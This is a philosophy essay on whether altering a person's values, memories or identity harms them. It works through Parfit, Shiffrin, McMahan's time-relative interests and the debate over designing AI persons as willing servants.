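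This reply compares the man both with the person he was and with the person he could be now, so it uses the temporal and counterfactual baselines together. In his case, both give the same result. But Nagel recognizes that only some possibilities can count, because blindness is no misfortune for a mole. It is harder to decide which ones count when an agent can alter people. If it could turn anyone into a great violinist, everyone it left alone would fall short of a life they could have had, but few of us would call them all unfortunate.

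### Was the contented man worse off?

A hedonist compares amounts of pleasure. Suppose that without the injury the man would have had forty more years as an adult, each with a balance of 6 units of pleasure over pain, and that with the custodian he has a balance of 7 units a year for the same forty years. On the hedonist's view, the injury then benefits him by 40 units. Hedonists can reply that adults enjoy many things an infant can't, so most real injuries of this kind do reduce people's pleasure. That may be true, but they still have to accept that an injury like this benefits someone whenever it increases his balance of pleasure over pain.

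Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking pleasures by quality as well as quantity and leaving the ranking to people who know both kinds. This may help with the injured man, but it helps less with Ada. She remembers the concerts, has tried the stamps, and prefers the stamps. Mill could disqualify her as a judge because she has lost the capacity to enjoy music, but the same rule would disqualify the original Ada, who had no capacity to enjoy a life of stamps.

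On a desire theory, the verdict depends on which desires count. The injured man gets everything he now wants. His adult plans will come to nothing, but he no longer has them, and a theorist who counts them anyway must explain why Parfit's abandoned wish to be a poet shouldn't count too. We could instead ask what the man would want if he knew all the relevant facts. But he has the mind of an infant and can't understand them, so we would have to imagine him with an adult mind again. This gives the verdict most people expect, but only because we have imagined the injury reversed. It wouldn't help with Ada, who already understands the facts and still wants her stamps.

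Objective list theories most easily explain why the injury was bad for him, because he lost knowledge, achievement and adult friendship. Their defenders have to say that he was harmed even though he has everything he wants. They also face a problem when an agent replaces one good with another. Suppose it turns a gifted musician into an equally gifted mathematician and gives her equally good new friends. She has as much achievement and friendship as before, so she may have lost nothing on the list, although the agent has taken away every pursuit and person she loved. Ada's case is easier for these theories because she lost her family and got only stamps in return.

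### Misfortunes that nobody feels

Hedonists often say that what you don't know can't hurt you. Nagel points out that, on this view, it is no misfortune for a man if his friends betray him and mock him behind his back, as long as he never suffers for it. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is bad. If betrayal were bad only because discovering it made us unhappy, it would be hard to see why the unhappiness was reasonable.

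The philosopher John Martin Fischer argued that a betrayal is bad for the victim even when another person would have stopped him from ever finding out. Fischer added that person to the example because most betrayals carry a risk of discovery, and we might really be reacting to that risk. *Death does not harm the one who dies* rejects both this argument and Nagel's. But it denies that death is a harm on the grounds that nobody remains for death to harm, which isn't true of Ada or the injured man.

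Nagel's argument about betrayal works better for people who don't know what happened than for people who know and don't mind. The betrayed man would be hurt if he found out, and the badness of the betrayal would explain why. Ada knows what the agent did and isn't hurt, so we can't argue from her distress that the alteration was bad. Nagel's example of a man who wastes his life cheerfully looking for a way to communicate with asparagus plants is closer to her case. Many readers will agree that the man's cheerfulness doesn't make his life a good one, though a hedonist has no reason to accept this.

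### Shiffrin and the rewritten will

Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, begins with the idea that preventing or relieving harm seems to matter more than providing benefits of the same size, and often more than providing larger ones. This priority would be hard to explain if harming someone merely meant making her worse off and benefiting her meant making her better off. Shiffrin thinks it makes more sense if a harm is a condition severely opposed or deeply foreign to a person's will. Pain is a clear example because it intrudes on someone who wants it to stop. A severe loss can also be a harm if it leaves someone in circumstances foreign to her self-conception and expectations.

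A life devoted to stamps, without her family, would have been about as far as possible from what Ada wanted before the alteration, but it is the life she wants afterwards. Whether it harms her therefore depends on whether we judge it by what she wanted before or by what she wants now.

If we consult Ada's present will, there is no conflict and so no harm. The same is true of Nagel's contented man. This reading also has the odd implication that an agent could do less lasting harm by altering people more thoroughly. Suppose the agent gives Ada a craving for stamps but leaves her ashamed of it. Shiffrin allows that a preference can itself be a harm if a person disowns it but can't get rid of it. If the agent then removes the shame, the conflict ends and so does the harm.

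We could use Ada's earlier will as the standard instead. Shiffrin's discussion of surgery offers some support for this. If a surgeon operates on a patient without her consent, merely to give her a benefit, she may be glad overall and still be entitled to compensation for the harm. But the surgeon didn't change the patient's will, so she can base her complaint on the will she still has. If conflict with an earlier will were enough to put someone in a harmed state, an atheist who becomes a nun after years of thought would be in one too, because convent life would once have been foreign to her will.

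Shiffrin's explanation of why death is a harm suggests a third answer. On her account, other harms obstruct a person's will, but death removes any possibility of exercising it. We might say that the agent did something similar by destroying the will Ada would have lived by. This fits Nagel's man, who has hardly any will left, better than it fits Ada, who still has a will and lives by it. To cover Ada's case, Shiffrin would have to count losing a particular will as a harm even when another replaces it.

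Rabenberg doubts that harm requires a conflict with the will. If someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then restores it, he harms you before he benefits you, although nothing he did obstructed your will. A defender of Shiffrin could answer that you would have objected if you had been able to. Rabenberg then describes Bob, who is so depressed that he wants nothing and isn't disposed to want anything. Breaking his arm still harms him. It may be hard to believe that a conscious person could lack a will so completely, but an agent that can rewrite a person's will could presumably erase it, and it would be strange if the agent could then injure that person without harming them.

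### Belshaw's adverse changes

In *Harm, Change, and Time* (2012), Christopher Belshaw argues that a person is harmed only if she undergoes an adverse intrinsic change or is prevented from undergoing a beneficial one. A broken bone is an intrinsic change, but a friend's secret change of heart alters only a person's relations to other people. Belshaw concludes that, apart from contrived cases, undiscovered betrayals and slanders don't harm their victims. He also denies that anything can harm us after we are dead, though he thinks death itself harms us because it changes us for the worse.

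On this account, if an agent secretly turned Ada's family against her and she never felt any effect, it would change only her relations to them, and Belshaw would deny that it harmed her. If it removed her love for them, it would change Ada herself, so it could harm her even if she never noticed. An agent also harms a child if it stops her mental growth at five, however happy she remains, because it prevents a beneficial change.

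However, we still have to decide which changes are adverse. Losing nearly all one's mental capacities is adverse by almost anyone's standard, so Belshaw's account works well for Nagel's man. Losing music and gaining a love of stamps is adverse by Ada's original values and beneficial by her altered ones. The account focuses on the change in her, but it doesn't specify which of those values we should use to judge it.

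### De Villiers-Botha's definition

Tanya de Villiers-Botha thinks that comparative accounts rely on unacknowledged value judgements. In *Harm* (2018), she argues that the counterfactual account only appears neutral between theories of well-being. *Harm as negative prudential value* gives up the comparison and defines harm by what a person disvalues from her own perspective, whatever her reasons. For example, a vegan enjoys a delicious meal without knowing that it contains animal products. The pleasure is good in itself, but the meal harms her because she disvalues eating animals.

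On the full definition, something harms a person if and only if at least one of these is true:

1. She knows about it and significantly disvalues it.
2. She will find out about it and will then significantly disvalue it.
3. She would significantly disvalue it if she knew about it or could make the relevant kind of judgement, given her prudential constitution.

Her prudential constitution is everything that causes her to value and disvalue things, including evolution, her individual development and her culture. To apply the third condition, we imagine the closest possible world in which she fully appreciates her situation while remaining the same kind of being and the same person. In that world, Nagel's man would presumably have an adult mind and be appalled by his situation, so the injury harmed him.

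Ada's case is more difficult because she knows about the alteration, can judge it, and doesn't disvalue it. The third condition would help only if her prudential constitution excluded what the agent did to her, but that constitution includes all the causes of her values, and the agent is now one of them. De Villiers-Botha allows for false consciousness, in which someone has very limited access to the facts or is under psychological duress, but Ada has the facts and nobody is pressuring her any more.

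De Villiers-Botha also allows people to change their minds about past harms. She imagines objecting to a compulsory flu vaccine each year as a violation of her autonomy, and then surviving a deadly outbreak that kills many unvaccinated people. If she then concludes that the vaccinations weren't a harm after all, on her account they weren't. This seems reasonable when someone has learned something. But suppose an agent breaks Ada's hands, lets her hate it for a year, and then alters her so that she no longer thinks it was a harm. That alteration shouldn't cancel the harm. De Villiers-Botha could accept only changes of mind that come from insight, but she would then need a way to tell an insight from an implanted opinion.

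### Pain that the patient forgets

An agent can erase someone's memories without changing their values. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for a painful operation that surgeons must perform without anaesthetic. Patients afterwards take a drug that makes them forget it. His nurse isn't sure whether he suffered for ten hours yesterday or will suffer for one hour later today. Parfit would much rather have had the ten hours yesterday, and most people share his preference.

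Parfit's preference could be due to the pain's being past, not to its being forgotten, since we are also relieved when an ordeal we do remember is over. Nagel mentions that our attitudes to past and future pain are very different. So the preference doesn't have to mean that forgotten pain doesn't matter. It doesn't make ten hours of pain a smaller harm than one, and someone choosing for a friend who was about to have one of the operations would surely choose the shorter.

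Suppose the pain reduces a patient's well-being by 10 units while it lasts, and remembering it would reduce her well-being by another 4 over the following years. Wiping her memory prevents only the loss of 4. An anaesthetic would have prevented the full loss of 14 by stopping the pain from happening.

Erasing a memory can also cause further harm. A patient who doesn't know what happened can't explain her scars, avoid the surgeon next time or complain. She may also care about knowing the truth about her own life. If these losses total more than 4 units, she is worse off with the drug than with the memory. A patient who asked for the drug, and whose doctor keeps a record, will probably lose much less.

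An agent could use this method on Ada every night, operating on her without anaesthetic and wiping her memory before morning. Each operation lowers her well-being by 10 units, so after a hundred nights she has lost 1,000 units, although she reports every morning that she slept well. Hedonists would count this as a great harm. Shiffrin would too, because Ada's will opposed the pain while she felt it. De Villiers-Botha's first condition also holds each night. This is a much clearer case of harm than the original alteration, because Ada's values are unchanged and she would be horrified if she saw a recording.

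### Wrongs without harm

Some violations cause no suffering even at the time. In *The Wrongness of Rape* (2000), the legal philosophers John Gardner and Stephen Shute describe a rape in which the victim is unconscious throughout, suffers no ill effects and never finds out. They classify this rape as harmless but insist that it is a serious wrong which the law should punish. They conclude that rape is wrong basically because it is the sheer use of a person, and that the harm it normally causes makes it worse.

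Arthur Ripstein makes a similar argument about trespass in *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), using an example much like that of the stranger who sleeps in an empty house. He thinks such a trespass is wrong and the law may prohibit it, because each person is entitled to decide how others use her body and property. By the same reasoning, the agent wronged Ada by taking over her mind for a purpose she hadn't chosen.

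*Rethinking the wrong of rape* (2021) disputes the claim that the rape in Gardner and Shute's case is harmless, arguing that they rely on an outdated conception of trauma. The reaction of a victim's central nervous system to a threatening event is distinct from her judgment of what happened and doesn't depend on deliberation. If that is right, the rape could have harmed her even though she never finds out about it. Gardner and Shute could stipulate that no such reaction occurs, but this would make their case less like real ones.

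Even with that stipulation, it is easier to show that the rape was wrong than that it was harmless, because whether it was harmless depends on the theory of harm. Belshaw's account would support Gardner and Shute if the rape caused no adverse intrinsic change in the victim. On de Villiers-Botha's definition, it harmed her because she would disvalue it if she knew. Shiffrin could agree, since she allows that there is more to a person's life than what that person experiences or believes.

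### How the agent changed Ada's values

How the agent changed Ada's values may also explain what is wrong with judging the alteration by her new values. On historical accounts of autonomy, whether a value is a person's own depends partly on how she acquired it. Alfred Mele argues for this in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) with a case about two philosophers. Ann works extraordinarily hard because she has developed a deep commitment to her work. Beth prefers to leave time for other things. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he has brainwashers secretly erase the values that compete with philosophy and implant values like Ann's. Their values now match, but Mele thinks that only Ann holds them autonomously.

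Mele points out that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life. She had no chance to assess the new values, and she can't get rid of them now. For the same reasons, Ada's love of stamps doesn't seem to be her own. Harry Frankfurt would disagree, because he held that a person's desires are her own if she wholeheartedly identifies with them, however she came to have them. On his view, Ada may be as autonomous as Ann.

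John Christman argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that a desire is autonomous only if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Her self-reflection must also be uninhibited, minimally rational and free of self-deception. Ada would have resisted if she had seen what the agent was doing, so her love of stamps fails this test. Christman later emphasized whether a person would feel alienated from a trait if she reflected on how it developed. An agent can manipulate that test more easily, because Ada now reflects with the values it gave her and may not feel alienated.

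A value that fails such a test isn't autonomous, but showing that someone was harmed takes a further argument. One argument treats autonomy as part of well-being. Losing autonomy then harms Ada in one respect, but a large enough gain can outweigh that harm. If the loss subtracts 15 points and we otherwise judge her well-being by her altered values, her gain falls from 60 to 45.

A stronger argument is that values with the wrong history can't be used to score a life. We then ignore the 60-point gain and count only the loss of 50 by Ada's original values. But if her love of stamps counted for nothing, burning her collection now would be no loss to her, which is hard to believe. A defender can reply that her altered values can't justify the alteration, because of their history, but still matter when we decide how to treat her afterwards.

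A doctor who restored Ada's old values without asking her would bypass her capacities too. If values produced by such a change could never count as her own, her love of music would not count as her own after the doctor restored it. We might answer that it became hers during her original life and that the doctor only gave it back. This answer gives a reason to favour her original values other than that they came first.

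### The objection from upbringing

Parents also shape their children's values without consent. A child learns a language, a religion and a sense of what is disgusting before she can assess any of them, and she later uses these early values to assess other values. So historical accounts, like the appeal to values formed without interference, need a way to distinguish the agent's alteration of Ada from ordinary influence.

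Mele can reply that small children don't yet have the capacities that the brainwashers bypassed in Beth. Parents help to create these capacities. But an agent that fixes a love of stamps in a newborn also has nothing to bypass. To condemn what it does, we need to consider what the child will be able to do later. Ordinary upbringing usually leaves people able to question their parents' religion and sometimes leave it. An agent that makes a child's values permanent takes that ability away. Parents can also do this by isolating a child or teaching her that doubt is a sin, so this reply would condemn some kinds of upbringing, which seems reasonable.

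On Christman's account, a person can autonomously hold values her parents taught her, even if she never chose them, as long as she would not have resisted how they developed. Many people think about their upbringing and accept most of it, but they judge it partly by values it gave them, so their lack of resistance may show only that the upbringing worked. Christman also requires that nothing inhibit reflection. This helps when parents punish questions, but less when a child can ask anything and has learned to find her parents' answers convincing.

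A patient agent could make its influence on Ada look more like upbringing. Over a hundred conversations, it praises quiet work and gives her small reasons to skip rehearsals, then family dinners. She considers each suggestion and accepts it by the values she has at the time. The agent never bypasses her reasoning in any obvious way, yet she ends up with the same stamps. The change might still fail Christman's test if the process she attends to includes the agent's plan, because she might have resisted the first suggestion had she known where the agent meant to lead her.

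## When does an alteration replace a person instead of harming them?

In every comparison so far, we have assumed that the woman with the stamps is still Ada. Suppose the agent changed so much that Ada no longer exists and a new person has her body. The new woman never loved music and never had a family to lose, so it is hard to say that the agent made her worse off. Philosophers have studied this difficulty mainly by looking at choices that affect who will be born.

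### People who would not otherwise have existed

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a fourteen-year-old girl who chooses to have a child, a case much like the one Harman later used. Because she is so young, she gives her son a bad start that affects his whole life, though his life is still worth living. If she waited a few years, she would conceive from a different egg and sperm, so this son would never exist. That undermines what we want to tell her, which is that waiting would be better for her child.

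On the counterfactual account, we measure the harm to the girl's son by subtracting the score of his actual life from the score of his life in the closest world in which she waits. We can easily describe a world in which she waits, but her son isn't in it, so we have only one score.

The account finds no harm to the son, whether or not non-existence has a score. If we score it as zero, the son's life scores higher because it is worth living, so his mother's choice benefits him. Jeff McMahan, in *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests*, thinks non-existence has no score. If existing were better for someone than never existing, then never existing would have been worse for him, but there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. The other baselines don't help, since the son had no well-being before he was conceived and would not exist if his mother had done nothing.

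If the girl had waited, "her child" would have been better off only in the sense that she would have had a different child. Parfit compares this to saying that a general always makes his the winning side, which could be true because he wins his battles or because he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. Having a different child resembles changing sides.

The same thing can happen to a whole population. In another of Parfit's cases, a community uses up resources instead of conserving them. Compared with conservation, this makes life slightly better for three centuries and then much worse for many centuries. But the policy also affects whom people marry and when they conceive. Parfit illustrates this by asking how many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. After three centuries, nobody alive would have existed under conservation, so if their lives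 are worth living, the policy has harmed none of them.

Most people who consider these cases still think something is wrong with both choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents the puzzle as a conflict between that reaction and the intuition that what is bad must be bad for someone. Parfit gives up the intuition and proposes that, if the same number of people will live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This principle counts against the girl's choice without implying that she harmed anyone, but it is hard to extend to populations of different sizes. If we add up well-being, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living can count as better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent, a result Parfit called repugnant.

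Others look for a complaint that the son could make, such as that his mother violated his right to a good start in life. Parfit answers with a letter to *The Times* from a middle-aged man whose mother was fourteen when he was born. A politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and the man was furious at the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never existed. Someone so glad to be alive could waive this right, and the objection to his mother's choice would then disappear. Parfit admits that not everyone would waive it.

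Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, argues that the account can answer this objection and four others if we recognize that its comparisons depend on context. Context can change which alternative we use for comparison, but the son still wouldn't exist in any alternative where his mother waited.

### Changing someone who would exist anyway

Parfit's example of two medical programmes distinguishes choosing who will exist from changing someone who will exist anyway. Two rare conditions in women cause the same handicap in their children. Doctors can treat the first during pregnancy, so that the same child is born healthy. They can't treat the second, but it goes away within two months, so a woman can wait and have a different, healthy child. A programme for either condition would lead to a thousand more healthy children a year, but there is money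 for only one. Cancelling the programme for the first condition would be worse for the thousand children it could have cured, while cancelling the programme for the second would be worse for nobody.

The victim does not have to exist when the agent acts. If you leave broken glass in a wood and it cuts a child a hundred years later, you have harmed that child, provided she would have walked there unhurt if you had buried it. The counterfactual account requires the same person to exist in both outcomes, and Ada does as long as she survives the alteration.

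Parfit thinks the two programmes are equally worthwhile, and that it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for a particular person. McMahan disagrees. Suppose that, for the same sacrifice, you could either save a sixty-year-old stranger, who would then live to eighty, or cause a person who will live to eighty to exist instead of a different person who would die at sixty. Either act adds twenty years of good life, but most people think there is more reason to save the stranger. McMahan seems right about this case. Parfit's verdict on the programmes is compatible with that, because none of the children has been conceived when the money is allocated. Ada's case is like the stranger's, since both already have lives to lose.

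### Is the stamp collector still Ada?

On one family of views, a person survives as long as there is psychological continuity, which Parfit defines as overlapping chains of strong connections. Two consecutive days are strongly connected if they have at least half as many psychological links as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. You may remember nothing from the age of three and still be continuous with the child you were, because each day of your life was strongly connected to the next.

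Other views rely on physical continuity. McMahan thinks a person survives if the parts of her brain that generate consciousness keep working. Animalists think each of us is a human organism, which survives as long as its biological life continues. Whether a person survives a drastic alteration therefore depends on which criterion is used.

| What the agent does | Psychological continuity | Same conscious brain | Same living animal |
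|---|---|---|---|
| Erases every memory but leaves character and values | Survives if enough other links remain | Survives | Survives |
| Replaces every value but leaves memories | Survives if enough other links remain | Survives | Survives |
| Erases memories, values and character together | Does not survive | Survives | Survives |
| Moves her brain into a new body | Survives | Survives | Stays behind with the old body |
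| Destroys her and builds an exact replica | Survives, if any cause of the continuity will do | Does not survive | Does not survive |

Ada remembers the concerts and the family dinners, and she presumably kept her language, her skills and most of her beliefs, so she survives by all three criteria and the earlier comparisons stand. Someone might object that counting links gives her love for her family no more weight than her memory of a bus route. If a few central values mattered more than everything else, replacing them could end her existence. But then a religious convert might not survive his conversion, and few people believe that.

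If survival depends on psychological continuity, the speed of an alteration also matters. If the agent replaced Ada's whole psychology overnight, the woman who woke up would have no psychological connection to the one who went to bed. If it replaced a small part each month, each day would be strongly connected to the next, and Ada would survive even though she ended up with the same psychology as in the overnight case. An agent could therefore avoid ending her existence by making the same changes slowly.

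McMahan supports his criterion with a thought experiment adapted from Bernard Williams. Someone will erase all your memories, beliefs, desires and character while your brain remains conscious, and then torture your body. It seems rational to be afraid, even though you will have no psychological connection to the victim. Defenders of psychological continuity can reply that fear is a poor guide here because we can't help imagining ourselves in the victim's place. But they must still hold that you will not be the one who feels the pain.

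### Parfit's spectrum

These criteria disagree about particular cases, but they also share a problem. Parfit imagines a series of operations on himself. In the first, surgeons do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of his cells with cells like those of Greta Garbo at thirty, so that the person who wakes up has lost some of Parfit's memories and enjoys acting. Each later operation replaces more cells. In the last, the surgeons destroy his brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter. Parfit clearly survives the first operation but not the last.

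If there must always be a yes-or-no answer to whether Parfit survives, then somewhere in the series one operation would leave him alive and the next would end his existence. The two differ by only a few cells and one small psychological change. Parfit finds it hard to believe that so small a difference could decide whether he survives, and even harder when nobody could ever find out where the boundary is. Carrying out the operations would not reveal it, because the first patient in the series to deny being Parfit could be wrong.

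The evidence suggests that our psychology depends on the brain and can change by degrees, so there is probably no sharp boundary to discover between altering a person and replacing them. There would be one if each of us had a soul, or some other indivisible thing that carried our psychology. Replacing more and more of the brain might then leave the mind untouched until, at some point, the mind changed completely. We could also choose a boundary, as a law sets the age of adulthood. But Parfit thinks it would be irrational to regard the operation just before an arbitrary line as ordinary survival and the one just after it as death.

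He concludes that in the middle of the series, the question of whether he survives has no answer. Once we know how much of his brain and psychology continues, there is nothing more to find out. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think even vague words like "heap" have sharp limits that nobody can know. Even if they are right, it would be odd for something as important as a death to depend on such a limit.

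### Can an agent avoid harm by being more thorough?

Suppose the agent can replace any percentage of Ada's psychology with that of a contented stamp collector. By her original values, each percentage point replaced lowers her yearly well-being by half a point, so a 60% replacement leaves her 30 points a year worse off. Suppose also that she survives a 60% replacement but not a 61% one.

The woman who wakes up after the larger operation isn't Ada. She would not have existed without the operation, and she likes her life, so she is in the same position as the fourteen-year-old's son. If the agent harmed nobody, it seems able to avoid the blame it would face for the smaller operation by performing the larger one.

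But Ada existed before the stamp collector, whereas the fourteen-year-old's son replaced nobody whom his mother could have harmed. The larger operation ended Ada's life, so it harmed her as death does, by taking away the good years she would otherwise have had. If she would have had thirty more years at 70 points each, and years after her death count as zero, she lost 2,100 points, however happy the stamp collector is. She would have lost 900 from the 60% replacement.

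This reply also avoids the dispute about which values to use. If Ada survives, someone can argue that we should score her life by her altered values. If she doesn't, those values belong to someone else, and we can score her life only by her own. The reply fits St. Jules's suggestion, in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, that killing and replacing someone is a more extreme form of manipulating her attitudes. Anyone who thinks that death does not harm the person who dies cannot use this reply, and would have to say that the agent wronged Ada without harming her.

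The reply still leaves a jump at the boundary, where one more percentage point raises the harm from 900 to 2,100. The jump is stranger if we score each life by the values held in it. Ada's score by that standard rises from 70 with no replacement towards 90 with a complete one, so a 60% replacement improves her life by 12 points a year, or 360 in all. With one more percentage point, that benefit of 360 becomes a loss of 2,100. And if Parfit is right that some cases in the middle have no answer, there is also no answer in those cases to whether the agent benefited Ada or ended her life.

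### Time-relative interests

McMahan removes this jump by measuring a person's stake in her future without first determining whether she survives. He builds on another of Parfit's arguments, in which a surgeon transplants each half of a fatally injured man's brain into the body of a different identical brother, whose own cerebral hemispheres have been destroyed. If only one half had survived, we would say that the man had survived. But two people wake up, and he can't be both. Parfit concludes that the man ceases to exist but keeps most of what matters in survival. Our self-interested reasons to care about our futures must therefore come from the relations that normally make up identity, not from identity itself.

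For McMahan, these relations are psychological connections, psychological continuity and the continuing capacity for consciousness, all within the same working brain. They can be stronger or weaker, whereas identity is all or nothing. He therefore proposes that the strength of a person's interest in a future good, which he calls a time-relative interest, depends on how great the good will be and how strongly these relations connect her now with herself when she will receive it. The simplest way to combine the two factors is to multiply them.

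Suppose that, before the alteration, Ada's connection to her unaltered future has a weight of 0.9 and her connection to her altered future has a weight of 0.2. If we score each life by the values she would hold in it, her interest in the unaltered future is 0.9 × 70 = 63, and her interest in the altered one is 0.2 × 90 = 18. The alteration therefore leaves her 45 points worse off. Without the weights, she would gain 20 points.

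The loss now grows smoothly as the agent replaces more of Ada. If the weight falls steadily from 0.9 to zero while the score rises from 70 to 90, her interest at the halfway point is 0.45 × 80 = 36, a loss of 27 from the original 63. Complete replacement takes away all 63 points, as death would. The agent therefore gains nothing by replacing her completely, and we don't need to decide when she stops being Ada.

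These results depend on stipulated weights. The alteration counts as a loss only if Ada's connection to her altered future is below 0.7, since 0.7 × 90 is 63. A weight of 0.2 may be too low for a woman who keeps her memories, beliefs and skills. Someone who thinks shared memories matter most could set the weight at 0.8, and the alteration would benefit Ada by 9 points.

The account also counts against a doctor's attempt to restore the musician, as does scoring by the values a person held just before a change. The woman the doctor asks has a strong interest in her life with the stamps, say 0.9 × 90 = 81, and a weak interest in becoming a musician again, say 0.2 × 70 = 14, so the cure would leave her 67 points worse off. McMahan might welcome this result, because the musician is now almost a stranger to the woman.

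### Objections to the discount

The discount applies to ordinary lives too. A twenty-year-old is only loosely connected with the person she will be at seventy, so her present interest in not having lung cancer then is fairly weak, and smoking may not be against her interests overall. That seems wrong to most people. Parfit, whose own view raises the same problem, suggests that great imprudence may be immoral, because we should not do to our future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people. Her smoking would then be immoral, but this doesn't support the ordinary belief that she is being foolish about her own life.

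Discounting seems even less plausible for suffering. If the agent left Ada in constant agony, at −90 points a year, a weight of 0.2 would reduce this to −18. But McMahan's example of the erased mind suggests that she should dread the pain almost in full. He accepts that the discount matters less, perhaps much less, for suffering than for lost benefits. Using two different discounts is less tidy, but it gives better verdicts when an agent hurts people after cutting their links with the past.

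A harder objection concerns injuries at the very start of life. McMahan devised the account partly to explain why death is worse for a young adult than for a fetus, even though the fetus loses more years of life. As *Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) explains, an early embryo has no psychology to link it with its future, so it has no time-relative interest in that future. But this implies that it also has no such interest in avoiding an injury that will damage the rest of its life.

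McMahan used to object to prenatal injury on the ground that it will frustrate the interests the person has later, but he now thinks this explanation often fails. He imagines a pregnant woman who refuses folic acid and takes daily saunas, and whose daughter is born with spina bifida as a result. The same daughter would otherwise have been born without it. Her condition leads her to a different career, partner, friends and values, and as an adult she cares about the people and projects she actually has. She could reasonably think of the healthy woman she might have been as someone else, and it may never be rational for her to regret the injury. McMahan calls this the Divergent Lives Problem and compares it to a non-identity problem within a single life.

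He concludes that injuring a fetus in this way is relevantly like creating a worse-off person instead of a better-off one. Since he is sure that the injury is seriously wrong, he infers that creating the worse-off person must be more seriously wrong than most people think. A critic could just as well reject the discount and say that the mother harmed her daughter by making her life as a whole worse. An agent that fixed a love of stamps in a newborn would be in the same position as the mother, because the newborn has few interests that the change could frustrate and the adult will be glad to have her stamps.

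McMahan's *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account* describes and then answers a formal objection from Tim Campbell. The objection concerns a choice among three outcomes for two newborns.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | dies at birth | dies at 30 | dies at 70 |
| Ben | dies at 80 | dies at 80 | dies at birth |

Y is better than X because Alex gets thirty years and Ben loses nothing. Z is better than Y if, as the discount implies, forty more years matter more to a thirty-year-old than eighty years do to a newborn. But the preferences then form a cycle, because X is better than Z. Both boys are newborns in that comparison, and eighty years is longer than seventy.

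McMahan accepts that our judgements form a circle and tries to show that this is harmless. On his view, the same years count for more if Alex would otherwise die at thirty, when he has a strong interest in living on, than if he would otherwise die at birth. If all three options are available, McMahan thinks there is a strong case for Y, which gives the boys a total of 110 years. He may be right about why our judgements form a circle, but an agent that used these interests to compare possible alterations two at a time might never find one it preferred to all the others.

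### Beings made to welcome their treatment

In *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, Douglas Adams describes a cow-like animal that people have bred to want to be eaten and be able to say so. It comes to the table, recommends parts of its own body and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. One diner is horrified, but another says this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten.

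The animal in Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* was bred to want to be eaten. It never had other values, and it would not have existed without the breeding programme, so we cannot use its past or an alternative life as a baseline to show that the breeders harmed it. If someone had instead given this wish to an ordinary cow, we could appeal to the life the cow wanted before.

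Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve*, defends creating artificial people on similar grounds. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that can build a person with almost any built-in desires, such as someone who enjoys clean, folded laundry as much as we enjoy a good meal. Petersen thinks this person would have the same moral standing as we do, and that it is hard to find anything wrong with creating her and letting her do what she loves, even if it happens to serve us.

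Petersen answers the objection that the designed person's desires would not be free by imagining that natural selection eventually produces people with unusually strong desires of some kind. We would not call them unfree, and the machine could make a molecular duplicate of one of them. If only the duplicate lacked autonomy, then autonomy would depend on where someone came from, even between two people who were otherwise identical. Mele would accept that origins matter, since he thinks the brainwashed Beth lacks an autonomy that Ann has. But Petersen thinks we confuse designing someone with brainwashing a person who already has contrary desires, which is what happened to Beth.

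In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) worry about the temptation to create artificial servants who would cheerfully die for us. They think any AI with the moral standing of a human being should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its designers gave it. They also recommend that designers avoid anything that would be heinous by the standards of any reasonable and widely held moral theory. A simple utilitarian might approve of happy, disposable servants, but someone who bases morality on individual rights would not, so under this rule designers should not make them.

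The objection to designing willing servants doesn't depend on showing that they are worse off than they would otherwise have been. Schwitzgebel (2025) makes this explicit in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, comparing such a design to creating a race of slaves even if the servants take the utmost pleasure in their work. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing willing servants would violate their autonomy. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) also opposes creating obedient servants of human-level intelligence, but concedes that it could be acceptable in some scenarios.

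The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Petersen says that his artificial people could reflect on their desires and reason themselves out of them, as Gandhi did with his desire for food. If he is right, they would have much of the freedom that Schwitzgebel and Garza ask for. The dispute would then be mostly about self-respect, and whether someone who places no value on her own life can have it. The laundry enthusiast might have plenty of self-respect, but Adams's animal seems to have none, and its enthusiasm makes the scene more disturbing.

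Suppose one engineer gives an artificial person a love of laundry just before switching her on, and another engineer makes the same change to a similar person a minute after switching her on. It would be strange if only the second engineer could have done harm. Time-relative interests explain why the minute hardly matters, since the second person has not yet developed any psychology to connect her with a different future. Once she has had ten years of friendships and projects of her own, the same change could take away nearly everything she cares about.

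An agent also could not use Petersen's defence of creation to excuse what it did to Ada. If the agent destroyed her and built a contented servant from the same atoms, his argument might show that the agent had not wronged the servant, but Ada would still have lost thirty years with her music and her family.

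## What do disability, brain stimulation and dementia show about changed judges?

Ada's scores are hypothetical, but injury, treatment and disease change real people. Some of them have told researchers or doctors how they judged their lives afterwards. Someone who becomes disabled usually stays competent to judge her life, although much of it has changed. Someone with electrodes in his brain may judge differently depending on whether the current is on. Dementia gradually removes a person's ability to judge her life as a whole.

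### Do people adapt to disability?

The psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman published *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* in 1978, and people often cite it as proof that we get used to almost anything. They interviewed 22 winners of large lottery prizes, 22 people who had won nothing, and 29 people who had been paralysed in accidents within the past year. Everyone rated their happiness from 0 to 5.

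| Average rating | Lottery winners | Comparison group | Paralysed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past happiness | 3.77 | 3.32 | 4.41 |
| Present happiness | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
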